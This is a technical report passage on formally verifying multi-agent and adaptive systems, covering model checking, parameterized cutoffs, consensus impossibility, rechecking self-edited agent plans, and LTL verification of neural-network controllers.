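- The formula doesn't contain ○, because the number of steps before an event depends on the order.

The second condition matters because a violation can depend on which agent acts first. If two agents have separate full batteries and one request each, the formula □¬(e₁ = 3 ∧ e₂ = 2) is false only if agent 2 works first, so a model checker that tried only the other order would miss the violation. The third condition matters because an idle battery agent can charge its full battery forever, going from (3,0) to (3,0). A model checker that always chose this step would never explore the other agents' actions.

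Symmetry reduction treats identical agents as interchangeable, so we only need to count how many are in each state. For ten agents with eight states each, this reduces the number of combinations from 1.07 billion to 19,448. The reduction is sound only if swapping any two agents turns every possible step into another possible step and every initial state into another initial state. A scheduler that favours agent 1 would break this condition.

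The propositions in the formula must also not depend on which agent is which. "Every agent's requests get done" treats all agents alike, but checking it means following each agent separately. If we keep only the counts, a trace on which agent 1 waits forever can look the same as one on which the agents take turns waiting. Kouvaros and Lomuscio solve this problem with a lemma showing that, in a system of identical agents, a requirement holds for every agent exactly when it holds for agent 1. We can therefore keep agent 1 separate and count only the other nine, which takes 8 × 11,440 = 91,520 states.

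Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the proof doesn't need. The earlier proof that the agent with θ = 1 never runs flat, □(e ≥ 1), needs to distinguish only the energies 0, 1 and "2 or more", so the same small model covers a battery of any size. Abstraction is sound if every real step has a counterpart in the abstract model and each abstract state determines whether the formula's propositions are true. Like any model with extra traces, an abstract model can still produce false counterexamples. If we merged 1 with "2 or more", the abstract agent could work at energy 1 and run flat, which the real agent never does.

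### Which properties compose

The cheapest way to deal with the combined model is not to build it. If each of ten agents satisfies □(eᵢ ≥ 1), then together they satisfy

□(e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀ ≥ 10)

because each term is at least 1 at every step. This works if each agent's proof allows for anything the other agents might do. The two agents with a shared battery fail this test, since each proof assumes that nobody else uses the energy. The converse is false too: a total of 10 is compatible with several flat batteries.

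In *Verification of Complex Adaptive Systems*, Bortolussi, Cabri and colleagues note that agents may also join or leave during a run, and suggest stating goals as proportions of agents instead of absolute numbers. In this example, the minimum total energy changes whenever an agent arrives, but the minimum average stays at 1.

Liveness is more treacherous. Suppose a buyer's agent pays once the goods have arrived, and a seller's agent delivers once the money has arrived. They satisfy

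◇*delivered* → ◇*paid*

◇*paid* → ◇*delivered*

Each agent does its part if the other does, but this doesn't guarantee that either event will happen. Both formulas are true on a trace where neither event ever happens. On such a trace, the agents wait for each other forever, and fairness doesn't help because neither step is ever enabled.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, we prove one agent's guarantee from an assumption about the others, and then prove the assumption. This is sound if the assumptions aren't circular. If the seller delivers without waiting for the money, ◇*delivered* holds unconditionally and ◇*paid* follows. We can check the two agents separately, without constructing their product.

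For safety, even a circle is acceptable if each agent relies only on what the other did at earlier steps. Take two robots that share a corridor, and let g₁ and g₂ mean that robot 1 and robot 2 are in their own lanes. Each robot keeps to its lane as long as the other has done so:

¬(g₂ U ¬g₁)

¬(g₁ U ¬g₂)

The first formula means that robot 1 never leaves its lane unless robot 2 left its own at an earlier step. If some robot ever leaves its lane, there is a first step at which this happens. If robot 1 leaves at that step, robot 2 was in its lane at every earlier step, which contradicts the first formula. If robot 2 leaves, the second formula gives the same contradiction. So □(g₁ ∧ g₂) is true. The word "earlier" is essential because if each robot kept to its lane only while the other was doing so at the same step, both could leave together.

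This proof relies on a first moment of violation, which a liveness property doesn't have. To remove the circular dependency between buyer and seller, we need another order for the induction. They could trade in instalments. The buyer makes the first payment unconditionally, the seller delivers part k after payment k, and the buyer makes payment k + 1 after part k arrives. Each promise after the first now depends on an earlier one, so by induction every part arrives.

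### Any number of agents

A designer may not know how many agents a system will have. The model is finite for each fixed number of agents, but there are infinitely many numbers to check, and a system that works with 100 agents might fail with 101. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system works for every number of agents.

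We can see why by letting a row of agents imitate a computer, with each agent holding one cell of its memory. A program that halts uses only finitely many cells, so it also halts in a long enough row. If the row is too short, the agents run out of cells and stop without reaching *halted*. The system therefore satisfies □¬*halted* for every number of agents exactly when the program never halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

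We can avoid this result by restricting what the agents can do. For agents that share counters, *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) finds that safety is undecidable in general but becomes decidable under some restrictions, such as when agents can't test whether a counter is zero. Surprisingly, a problem can also be easier when the number of agents is left open than when it is fixed. *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025) studies processes with clocks and unknown timing constants. For any fixed number of processes, three or more, no algorithm can decide whether some choice of constants lets a process reach a given location. If the number is left open, the question is decidable for a class of these systems.

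One useful kind of restriction guarantees a cutoff, which is a number c such that a property holds for every system with at least c agents exactly when it holds for the system with c agents. For example, in a token ring, where agents take turns by passing a single token, the cutoff for LTL properties of one agent is 2, according to a theorem restated in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014). The theorem assumes that the agents' steps are interleaved and that the whole ring shares no inputs.

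Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove a particularly simple cutoff for identical agents whose actions are either private to one agent or common to all. For a requirement on every group of k agents, the cutoff is k. Their proof has two directions:

- Any behaviour of the first k agents in a large system is also possible in a system with only those k. We just leave out the other agents' private actions.
- Any behaviour of k agents is also possible in a larger system. The extra agents copy agent 1: whenever it takes a private action, they take the same one straight afterwards, so they are always ready for the next common action.

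The copying adds steps during which nothing changes for the first k agents. The theorem excludes ○ because a formula with ○ could be used to detect these steps and so count the agents. The model also allows all agents to do nothing forever, so a response property such as □(*req* → ◇*done*) needs a fairness assumption.

For independent battery agents, the theorem only confirms the obvious point that the eight-state table is enough to prove that no battery runs flat, however many agents there are. It is more useful when agents have to synchronise. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's test with robots that move forward in step, an ordinary model checker could not build the model for 90 robots within an hour. With the cutoff, checking a system of two robots took under 0.1 seconds, and the result holds for any larger number.

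Real swarms often break such restrictions. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) does not fix the size of the ring. It shows that safety is decidable if the robots move synchronously. If they move asynchronously, safety is undecidable in general but decidable for a particular class of algorithms.

Another approach, used by Kouvaros and Lomuscio in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), combines counting with abstraction. A simple version records only whether each state contains no agents, one agent, or two or more. For battery agents this gives at most 3⁸ = 6,561 abstract states, however many agents there are. The abstraction can cause false alarms, because when an agent leaves a state marked "two or more", two or more may remain. The abstract model therefore has a run on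 which agents keep leaving forever. A real system in which each agent works once and then stops has no such run, because the work eventually runs out.

Fault-tolerant voting has its own methods because the rules depend on the number of agents. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) uses an algorithm in which n agents each send a vote for 0 or 1 to all the others. Up to t agents, where n > 3t, may be faulty and send different votes to different agents. An agent adopts a value if it receives at least n − t votes for that value, and otherwise adopts neither.

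Two correct agents can't adopt different values, because they would need 2(n − t) votes between them. Each correct agent votes for one value and each faulty one can vote for both, so there are at most n + t votes. Then 2(n − t) ≤ n + t, which means n ≤ 3t, contrary to the assumption that n > 3t.

Eichler and Jacobs verify such a component for all n, then replace it with a single synchronous step in the model of a larger algorithm. Adding synchronous steps makes the general problem undecidable, but their procedure still gives a definite answer if the number of these steps in a run has a known limit.

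### Agreement needs time

The voting algorithm can end without a decision. Suppose we want agreement on 0 or 1, and termination. Agreement is a safety property, □¬(*decided*₀ ∧ *decided*₁), where *decided*₀ means that some agent has decided on 0. Termination is the liveness property that every agent that doesn't crash eventually decides.

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered agents that must choose between 0 and 1. They proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that the agents never disagree (safety) and that every agent that doesn't crash eventually decides (liveness). The result assumes that both decisions are possible, since otherwise the agents could always choose 0. The proof shows that any protocol that guarantees agreement has a run in which both decisions remain possible forever, so no agent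 ever decides.

First, some initial state is open. If none were, changing the inputs from all 0 to all 1, one agent at a time, would produce two consecutive initial states that differ only in one agent's input but lead to different decisions. If that agent crashed before doing anything, the other agents couldn't tell the two states apart, yet they would have to decide differently in each.

Second, from any open state, the agents can deliver any waiting message m, possibly after some other steps, and still be in an open state. If they couldn't, there would be a state where delivering m immediately leads to 0, but taking some other step first and then delivering m leads to 1.

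- If the two steps belong to different agents, their order makes no difference to the resulting state, so it can't change the decision.
- If they belong to the same agent, let that agent pause. The others must decide without it, because it might have crashed. But it can then wake up and take its steps in either way, one of which leads to 0 and the other to 1. One of these contradicts what the others have already decided.

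If we repeat the second step, always with the oldest waiting message, we get an infinite run in which every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but no agent ever decides. The run is fair, so a fairness assumption doesn't exclude it. The agents can fail to decide because they can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one.

A limit on delays would let them do so. The usual assumption, partial synchrony, is that such a limit holds from some unknown moment on. If *timely* is true while messages arrive within the limit, we can aim for ◇□*timely* → ◇*decided*, where *decided* means that every working agent has decided. Like the stability formula, it requires nothing of the agents if the disturbances never stop. (Another way out is to let agents toss coins and decide with probability 1.)

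*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, follows this division in a partial TLA+ specification for software agents that agree on actions. The safety property, that no two agents commit to incompatible actions, requires no timing assumption. The liveness property, *ConditionalLiveness*, assumes partial synchrony and at most f compromised agents out of at least 3f + 1, the same bound as in the voting algorithm. With five agents, this bound allows only one compromised agent.

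However, the timing condition appears only in the comments. The formula is "eventually, every agent has committed or failed", so a model checker would test it without the condition. The formula is also true if every agent fails. Goujon acknowledges that the specification can't run yet because parts such as the transition relation are missing, and leaves open how the agents would recover from a period of slow messages.

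### What agents know and can enforce

An LTL formula that is true of a system stays true if we remove some of the system's traces. Some important statements about agents can become false when we remove traces, so LTL can't express them.

Some properties of multi-agent systems concern what agents know. Epistemic logic expresses them with an operator Kᵢ. The formula Kᵢφ ("agent i knows φ") is true in a state if φ is true in every reachable state that looks the same to agent i. Suppose a secret bit is either 0 or 1 and an observer sees nothing. The observer never knows that the bit is 1. But if we remove all traces on which the bit is 0, the observer knows that it is 1, although what the observer sees hasn't changed.

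In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's robot example, each robot has a sensor that may be wrong by one position. It halts when the sensor reads 3 or more, and the goal region consists of positions 2 to 4. The robots satisfy

□(*halted*ᵢ → Kᵢ *goal*ⱼ)

for any two robots i and j, so a robot that has halted knows that the others are in the goal region. It doesn't know that they have halted too, because their sensors may have given lower readings.

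The other kind concerns what agents can bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ, which means that the agents in the coalition A have strategies that guarantee ◇φ, whatever the other agents do. We can apply this to an expense process from *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026). A traveller sends a claim to either an expense handler or a manager. Either can approve or deny it, and the handler can also return it for resubmission.

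| Coalition A | Is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇*approved* true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | no | whoever gets the claim can deny it |
| Traveller and manager | yes | the traveller chooses the manager, who approves |
| Traveller and handler | yes | the traveller chooses the handler, who approves |
| Handler and manager | no | the traveller can put off the choice for ever |

If we remove the manager's option to approve, the system has fewer traces and the second answer changes to "no". An LTL formula that holds on every trace of a system still holds when some traces are removed, so no LTL formula is equivalent to the property in the second question.

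For goals written in LTL, De Giacomo and colleagues show that finding such strategies can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification, even though they assume that every agent sees the whole history. They also consider what one agent can achieve under assumptions about the others. Suppose the traveller assumes that the manager denies everything, while the handler approves every well-documented claim and returns the rest. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the traveller can guarantee approval by always choosing the handler, but the traveller also has to assume that the documentation is good at some resubmission. Their process does not require this, and if the documentation stays poor, the claim goes back and forth for ever.

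## Systems that change their own behaviour

So far, the battery agent's threshold θ and the handover pair's threshold h have stayed fixed during each run. An adaptive agent may change such a rule while it runs, and a proof about the old rule may then no longer apply.

The consequences for verification depend on what can change. Some agents only adjust a number within known limits, and others switch among a few modes that their designers wrote in advance. We can build both kinds of change into the model, so that one check covers every possible change. Open-ended learning is harder to verify because the agent may learn a rule that nobody has modelled.

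### A threshold that moves

Suppose the battery agent can set θ to 1 or 2 at every step. We make θ a third state variable and let it change freely, which gives 16 states. This model includes the traces of every method of choosing between 1 and 2, so whatever we prove about the model is true of all of them.

All three properties still hold:

- Safety: the agent works only when e > θ, so it has at least 2 units of energy before it works and at least 1 afterwards.
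- Liveness: while a request waits, the agent charges. Its energy reaches 3 within two steps, and 3 is above both thresholds.
- Stability: when no request is pending, the agent charges whatever θ is.

The liveness proof needs a new rank, however. The old one was θ + 1 − e, the number of charging steps still needed. If e and θ both rise from 1 to 2 during a charging step, this number stays at 1. The rank 3 − e falls at every charging step, regardless of how θ changes.

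With a wider range, some of the properties fail.

| Values θ may take | Battery never flat | Every request done | Settles with a full battery and no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1 or 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 2 or 3 | yes | no | no |

If θ can reach 3, we can repair liveness by assuming □◇(θ ≤ 2). A waiting agent charges until its battery is full and stays there, so it works the next time θ is 2 or less. No such assumption repairs safety when θ can reach 0, because a single step with θ = 0 in the state (1,1) is enough to empty the battery.

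Stability needs more care if the agent can change what counts as settled. A heating controller that adjusts its own target temperature has to settle again after each adjustment, and if it never stops adjusting, it may never settle. We can treat these adjustments as a kind of input:

◇□(¬*in* ∧ ¬*change*) → ◇□s

This formula requires nothing of a controller that adjusts its target forever. If that matters, we also need ◇□¬*in* → ◇□¬*change*, which means that if outside input stops for good, the controller eventually stops adjusting.

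### Switching between modes

Checking each mode separately is not enough. Take an agent with two modes, A and B, each of which handles a request in two steps, first preparing it and then finishing it. The modes use different formats, so the agent loses its preparation when it switches. If it stays in either mode, it satisfies □(*req* → ◇*done*). If it switches at every step, it starts the same request again and again:

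(A, unprepared), (B, unprepared), (A, unprepared), …

Either of two assumptions fixes this. If the agent switches only finitely often, it finishes any waiting request soon after the last switch, although we can't tell when the last switch will be. If it takes at least two steps in each mode before switching, it finishes every request within three steps. The worst case is a request that arrives just before the last step in a mode. Control engineers call this minimum stay in a mode a dwell time. For this agent, it would even be enough to assume that it takes a step without switching infinitely often, but then there is no deadline for finishing a request.

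Safety can also fail when an agent switches rules. We proved earlier that the battery agent with θ = 0 never runs flat if requests arrive at least two steps apart. Suppose the agent uses θ = 1 while requests are frequent and switches to θ = 0 when they become less frequent. If it switches in state (1,1), it immediately spends its last unit of energy. Each rule passed its check in its own environment, but the proof for θ = 0 covered only runs that start with a full battery.

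The agent can safely change to θ = 0 in any state that satisfies the inductive condition from that proof, because every run that starts in such a state is safe. The condition requires e ≥ 2 and, if a request is pending, that e = 3 and the request has just arrived, so the state (1,1) does not satisfy it.

### A temporal operator for change

Zhang and Cheng (2006), in *Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics*, specified such changes with an extension of LTL called A-LTL. It adds one operator, "adapts to", which we can write as

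φ ⇀[Ω] ψ

This is true of a trace if we can cut it in two so that the finite first part satisfies φ, the infinite rest satisfies ψ, and the two states on either side of the cut satisfy Ω. If Ω is *true*, we can leave it out.

LTL formulas are normally true or false of infinite traces, so A-LTL needs a rule for the finite part before a cut. Zhang's version, in *A Formal Approach to Providing Assurance to Dynamically Adaptive Software* (2007), repeats the last state of that part for ever and evaluates φ on the result. For example, if φ is □(*req* → ◇*done*) and the battery agent runs with θ = 1 on the busy trace, a cut after (2,1) is allowed because *done* is true there, but a cut after (1,1) is not, because the request would stay pending for ever. Zhang calls a state in which the old program has met all its obligations a fulfilment state.

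Let *old* and *new* be the specifications before and after the change, and let *asked* be true when the program receives a request to change. Zhang describes three common ways to make the change:

- One-point adaptation: (*old* ∧ ◇*asked*) ⇀ *new*. The program carries on until it reaches a fulfilment state, then switches. This works only if the old program always reaches such a state eventually.
- Guided adaptation: (*old* ∧ (◇*asked* ⇀ *restricted*)) ⇀ *new*. After the request, the program also obeys a restriction that leads it to a fulfilment state, such as accepting no new work.
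- Overlap adaptation: the new behaviour starts before the old one has ended, again under a restriction. The formula is ((*old* ∧ (◇*asked* ⇀ *restricted*)) ⇀ *true*) ∧ (◇*asked* ⇀ (*new* ∧ (*restricted* ⇀ *true*))).

Overlap suits services that can't pause. Zhang's example is a program that sends live audio and video and changes from 64-bit to 128-bit encryption mid-transmission. It stops accepting packets for the old encryption and starts accepting them for the new one, but it sends none with the new encryption until it has sent all the packets with the old encryption. The receiver therefore never gets the two kinds mixed.

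Zhang proves for all three methods that if *old* and *new* both imply the same invariant, the whole run satisfies it. The same is true of a response formula □(p → ◇q), where p and q concern single states. The agent that switched between A and B at every step is not a counterexample, because it switched while a request was still waiting, which the operator's definition rules out.

These results don't extend to every LTL formula. For example, the old and new programs may each satisfy "at most one payment", but a run that switches from the old program to the new one can contain two payments.

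Zhang also proves that A-LTL can't express anything that LTL can't, by building one automaton for *old* and another for *new* and connecting the accepting states of the first to the initial states of the second. The operator is useful because an engineer can specify each program separately and then combine the specifications. *Model checking of adaptive programs with mode-extended linear temporal logic* instead adds the current mode to the formulas and translates the problem for NuSMV, an existing model checker.

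### Systems that can adapt and systems that must

In Zhang's framework, a change starts with a request. *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (Merelli, Paoletti and Tesei, 2014) instead models systems that adapt only when they have to. A lower level contains the ordinary states and steps, and an upper level imposes a constraint, such as a speed limit. When no next step satisfies the current constraint, the system starts adapting towards another. Until it reaches a state that satisfies the new constraint, it has to obey only a minimum condition, which may be empty.

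Merelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptability. In the notation of this report, the CTL formulas are:

- Weak: ∃□((*adapting* → ∃◇*steady*) ∧ *progress*)
- Strong: ∀□((*adapting* → ∀◇*steady*) ∧ *progress*)

Here *steady* means that the system satisfies its current constraint, and *progress* excludes states where the system is stuck. A system is weakly adaptable if it has at least one run on which adaptation can still succeed whenever it starts. It is strongly adaptable if every adaptation succeeds on every run.

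One of their examples is a motion controller for an autonomous transport vehicle. The controller is strongly adaptable under one set of constraints. Under another, it is only weakly adaptable, because from one state it can either return to steady operation or keep adapting for ever.

Strong adaptability can be expressed in LTL as □((*adapting* → ◇*steady*) ∧ *progress*), and engineers need it when nobody controls which path the system takes. Weak adaptability has no LTL equivalent because it requires only that a suitable path exists. It is still useful to check because if a system fails it, no choice of steps will fix the problem. Both checks take time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the combined model.

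### Rovers that edit their plans

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, went further and let agents edit their own plans by evolutionary learning, which tries small changes and keeps those that work well enough. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human. Gordon's agents check properties more specific than this law after every edit.

Her running example is a planetary mission with three agents. A far rover, F, collects samples and data and delivers them to an intermediary rover, I, which delivers them to a lander, L. The lander can receive, transmit to Earth or pause. Each agent's plan is a finite automaton with two or three states. At each step, every agent chooses an action that its current state allows. It then observes the relevant actions of the others, and the combination determines its next state. The combined plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12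 states. Two properties matter:

- P1: □¬(*I delivers* ∧ *L transmits*), so that the lander never receives new data while it transmits old data.
- P2: □(*F delivers* → ◇*L receives*).

Gordon calls P1 an invariance property and P2 a response property. Her model checker confirmed that the original plans satisfy both.

We can draw a plan as a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with the actions that trigger it. Gordon proved which edits to a single plan, or to one that all the agents share, cannot break a property that held before.

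| Edit | Always keeps invariance? | Always keeps response? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow, or some of its actions | yes | yes |
| Move actions to another existing arrow from the same state, or to a loop at that state | yes | no |
| Move actions to a new arrow to a different state | no | no |
| Add an arrow, or add actions to one | no | no |

Moving an action to an existing arrow, or to a loop, preserves invariance because the agent could already take the action in that state and could already reach the state where it now leads, so no new action becomes possible anywhere. The order of actions can change, however, which can break a response property. If an action used to lead from a waiting state towards the response, and the edit turns it into a loop at the waiting state, the agent can repeat it for ever without reaching the response.

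When each agent edits its own plan, even moving actions can break invariance. Suppose the lander, L, replaces its arrow from "transmitting" to "receiving" with a loop at "transmitting". At the start, rover F may deliver while rover I receives and L transmits. Both rovers then go to their "delivering" states, but L stays in "transmitting". At the next step, I can only deliver and L may transmit again, which violates P1. In the original plan, L would have been in "receiving" by then.

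Removing arrows or actions is also safe in this case. If its transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action "transmit" without rechecking P1 or P2. But neither property requires data to reach Earth, so both still hold even if the lander never transmits again.

### When removing steps is safe

Removing an arrow between a trigger and its response doesn't break the response property, because the runs that used the arrow disappear as a whole, and removing traces can't make an LTL formula false of a system. The same is true of an edit in the middle of a run. The steps the agent took before the edit and the steps available after it all belong to the old plan, so the old plan allowed the whole run.

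But removing a step sometimes does more than remove traces. Suppose a learner deletes the charging step from (1,1) in the battery agent with θ = 1, so that this state has no successor. If only infinite runs count as traces, every run that reaches (1,1) disappears and liveness is still true. A real agent would be stuck there with a request pending. Under the usual convention of repeating the last state for ever, the edit adds a trace:

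(3,1), (2,1), (1,1), (1,1), …

This trace violates liveness, but □(e ≥ 1) still holds because the agent can't reach any new state. The learner should check that every reachable state still has a successor. Gordon notes that the learner must check for some infinite run in its plan, but that isn't enough here because the edited plan still allows the quiet trace, which has no requests.

Fairness causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent with a pending request can either wait or work, and we assume weak fairness, so the agent eventually works if working stays possible. Waiting for ever is then unfair, and the request completes. If an edit removes the working step, waiting for ever becomes fair because working is no longer possible. The edit has therefore added a fair trace in which the request never completes, so liveness fails. Gordon's theorem avoids this because her plans have no fairness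 conditions.

The principle also doesn't apply to weak adaptability, because an edit may remove the only path back to a steady state.

### Checking again after an edit

Other edits require another check, but the check need not start from the beginning. Gordon's general incremental algorithm starts in the reachable states where the edited action now leads somewhere else, follows that action first, and then searches as usual. The algorithm also updates only the affected part of the combined plan. In the worst case the search takes as long as a full one, because the edited action may lead to most of the plan.

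If the edit only adds actions to an existing arrow in a single plan, much simpler tests are enough. For an invariance property, the algorithm checks whether the arrow starts in a reachable state and, if so, whether any of the new actions is forbidden. For a response property □(p → ◇q), it accepts the edit if

- no new action is a trigger p, and
- either some old action on the arrow is not a response q, or all the new actions are responses.

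To show that this is sound, we take a run that uses a new action (the new run) and replace each occurrence of that action with an old action from the same arrow, which gives the old run. We choose an old action that isn't a response if there is one. Otherwise, all the old and new actions on the arrow are responses. In both cases the replacement adds no responses, so the responses that satisfied the property in the old run are also in the new run. The new run has no extra triggers, so it satisfies the property too.

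Gordon timed the algorithms on random plans for three agents. In the larger tests, each agent had 45 states, so the combined plan had 45³ = 91,125 states. The times are averages over 30 runs and exclude the time to build the combined plan.

| Edit and property | Full check | Fastest incremental check |
|---|---|---|
| Change where one action leads, invariance | 0.21 s | 0.0005 s |
| Change where one action leads, response | 0.18 s | 0.09 s |
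| Add an action to an arrow, invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Add an action to an arrow, response | 2,870 s | 0.000006 s |

Gordon's headline speedup, a factor of about half a billion, comes from the last row and depends heavily on how slow the full check was. That check looked for every violation, finding 12,553 per run on average, and cleared its marks before each nested search. The nested search described earlier keeps its marks and can stop at the first violation. In the tests where an edit changed where one action leads, no violations occurred, and a full check of a response property took only 0.18 seconds. The quick test would be about 30,000 times as fast as that check.

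The quick test for response properties is also overcautious. With 45 states per agent, half of its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon responds that an agent can try many edits in less time than one full check takes, until one passes. This is reasonable if the agent has plenty of alternatives, but the test may reject the edit that the agent needs most.

The starting plans were also unusual because Gordon removed all the triggers to make sure that the plans satisfied the response properties, which then held vacuously. The experiments therefore measure the algorithms' speed, but they don't show how often learning would damage a plan that already responded to requests.

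If we have a proof by induction, we can also recheck the proof instead of the system. Only the edited steps need attention. For the battery agent with θ = 1, we can use the condition e ≥ 1 for safety and the rank 3 − e for liveness. Suppose a learner proposes one of two edits:

- Charge instead of working in (2,1). The energy rises to 3, so the condition still holds and the rank falls. We can accept the edit.
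- Work instead of charging in (1,1). The energy falls to 0 and the condition fails, so we reject the edit.

A rejection may be a false alarm, because the edited state may be unreachable or another condition might work. An accepted edit is safe even during a run, provided the condition is true in the agent's current state.

### The size of a learner

We could avoid repeated checks by putting the learner into the model. A model checker would then examine every rule the agent could learn. But the model would have to contain the learner's memory, which is usually far larger than the system the learner controls.

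Suppose the battery agent learns by trial and error. It stores a table of estimates of how well each of its two actions works in each of its eight states, and it adjusts an estimate after each step. With 8 bits per estimate, the table has 16 × 8 = 128 bits, so it has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible settings. The agent has eight states without learning, and including the table raises this to 8 × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹³¹.

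A large number of states doesn't by itself make a check impossible. Gordon mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers model checked in 1994. Symbolic methods can handle such systems when a compact formula describes the reachable states. A learner's estimates are harder to describe this way because each depends on the history of rewards and, in many learning methods, on the other estimates. Not every combination of estimates is reachable, but the check also has to determine which ones are.

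It is usually better to leave the learner out of the model and limit what it can do. The thresholds 1 and 2 lead to different actions only in the state (2,1), where the agent works if θ = 1 and charges if θ = 2. Our earlier proof therefore covers any learner, even a neural network, that chooses freely in (2,1) and follows the usual rule everywhere else, however large its memory. The real agent needs a component that enforces the limit, such as one of the shields described in a later section.

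The limit also excludes some good rules. A learner restricted to thresholds 1 and 2 can never use θ = 0, even when requests are far enough apart to make it safe. If we allow more choices, we have to prove the properties again for the larger set.

Limits of this kind apply only to actions the model already contains. If the agent learns to draw power from a neighbour's battery, neither the old proof nor a check of the edited steps can show whether that battery will run flat, because the table of states has no row for the neighbour's energy. Gordon's analysis leaves out edits that change the set of possible actions, and Merelli and colleagues also assume a fixed set of states and adaptations. Someone has to extend the model before a new action can be checked.

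## Agents controlled by neural networks

Once an engineer freezes a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the network is a fixed rule for choosing the agent's actions. We can ask whether this rule is safe, live and stable, as we did for the battery agent. The methods below check the network with these fixed weights, not the learning process. If someone trains the network further, the old result no longer applies.

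A network with fixed weights can still adapt in some ways. If it is recurrent, it has a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses at the next. It can therefore react differently to the same observation later in a run. The model includes this memory, so the check covers any change of behaviour that comes from it.

### The closed loop

The main example here is the framework of Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. The environment's state x is a list of real numbers, such as positions and angles. At each step,

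- each agent observes x, perhaps only in part,
- its network computes an action and a new memory from the observation and the old memory, and
- the environment moves to one of the states that the actions allow.

The environment may have several possible next states, for example because of wind. A state of the whole system consists of x and all the agents' memories, so there are infinitely many states.

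The formulas are those of LTL, except that each atomic proposition is a linear inequality about x, such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 5.

Much research on neural networks checks one prediction at a time, for example whether a small change to an image can change its label. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that agents need a different approach because each action affects the network's next input. A network that passes every test of a single decision might still steer a vehicle slowly off the road.

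Many networks are built from the function ReLU(v), which equals v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. We can write the battery agent's rule as a small network of this kind:

w = ReLU(ReLU(e − θ) − ReLU(e − θ − 1) + p − 1)

When e is a whole number, w is 1 if the agent works and 0 if it charges. But if e can be any real number, the state θ = 1, p = 1, e = 1.5 gives w = 0.5. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so the designer has to decide what 0.5 means. If the agent works whenever w is at least 0.5, working lowers e to 0.5, which violates □(e ≥ 1). The original rule also fails in this state, which our safety proof doesn't cover because it assumed whole numbers.

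### Bounded and unbounded formulas

Whether a bounded formula holds depends only on a fixed number of steps ahead. Such a formula uses ○ and the logical connectives, or operators with a deadline, such as □ over the next ten steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide every bounded formula if the system is piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many linear rules describe it, each for its own region. ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

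To check a formula about the next k steps, the algorithm works like bounded model checking, with a copy of the variables for each step. Here, finding no counterexample proves that the formula holds, because nothing after step k can affect its truth. The algorithm has to encode the whole formula at once because a system can satisfy φ ∨ ψ without satisfying either φ or ψ.

This doesn't work for □ and ◇ without a deadline, because no fixed number of copies is enough. No algorithm can decide all unbounded formulas. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using a known result that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program. They choose an environment that copies the agent's action into the next state, so the system only runs the network. It is then undecidable whether an output eventually exceeds a given value.

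*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system controlled by a neural network, whether it reaches a given set of states, even if the network computes its action from the current state alone. The proof uses a network that imitates a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a line number and two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

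The network reads the line number ℓ and the two counters and outputs their next values, and the environment passes these back unchanged. The network therefore has to determine which line it is on. For whole numbers, one expression that does this is

ReLU(ℓ − j + 1) − 2·ReLU(ℓ − j) + ReLU(ℓ − j − 1)

which is 1 if ℓ = j and 0 otherwise. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for the whole construction. The system reaches the last line exactly when the machine stops, so even "the system never reaches this state" is undecidable.

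For many piecewise-linear environments, a search that looks one step further each time will eventually find a safety violation if one exists, but it may never end if none exists.

A computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so a deployed network has only finitely many memory states. This makes little practical difference, because a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states.

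### Looking a few steps ahead

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate their two methods for bounded formulas with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step. Its output z is also its memory and starts at 0. At each step the network computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

Suppose we want to prove that z ≤ 2 after two steps, and again after three.

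**Bound propagation through time** keeps a lowest and a highest value for each variable. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 at each step:

| Step | Bounds on z | Is z ≤ 2 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | yes |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | no |

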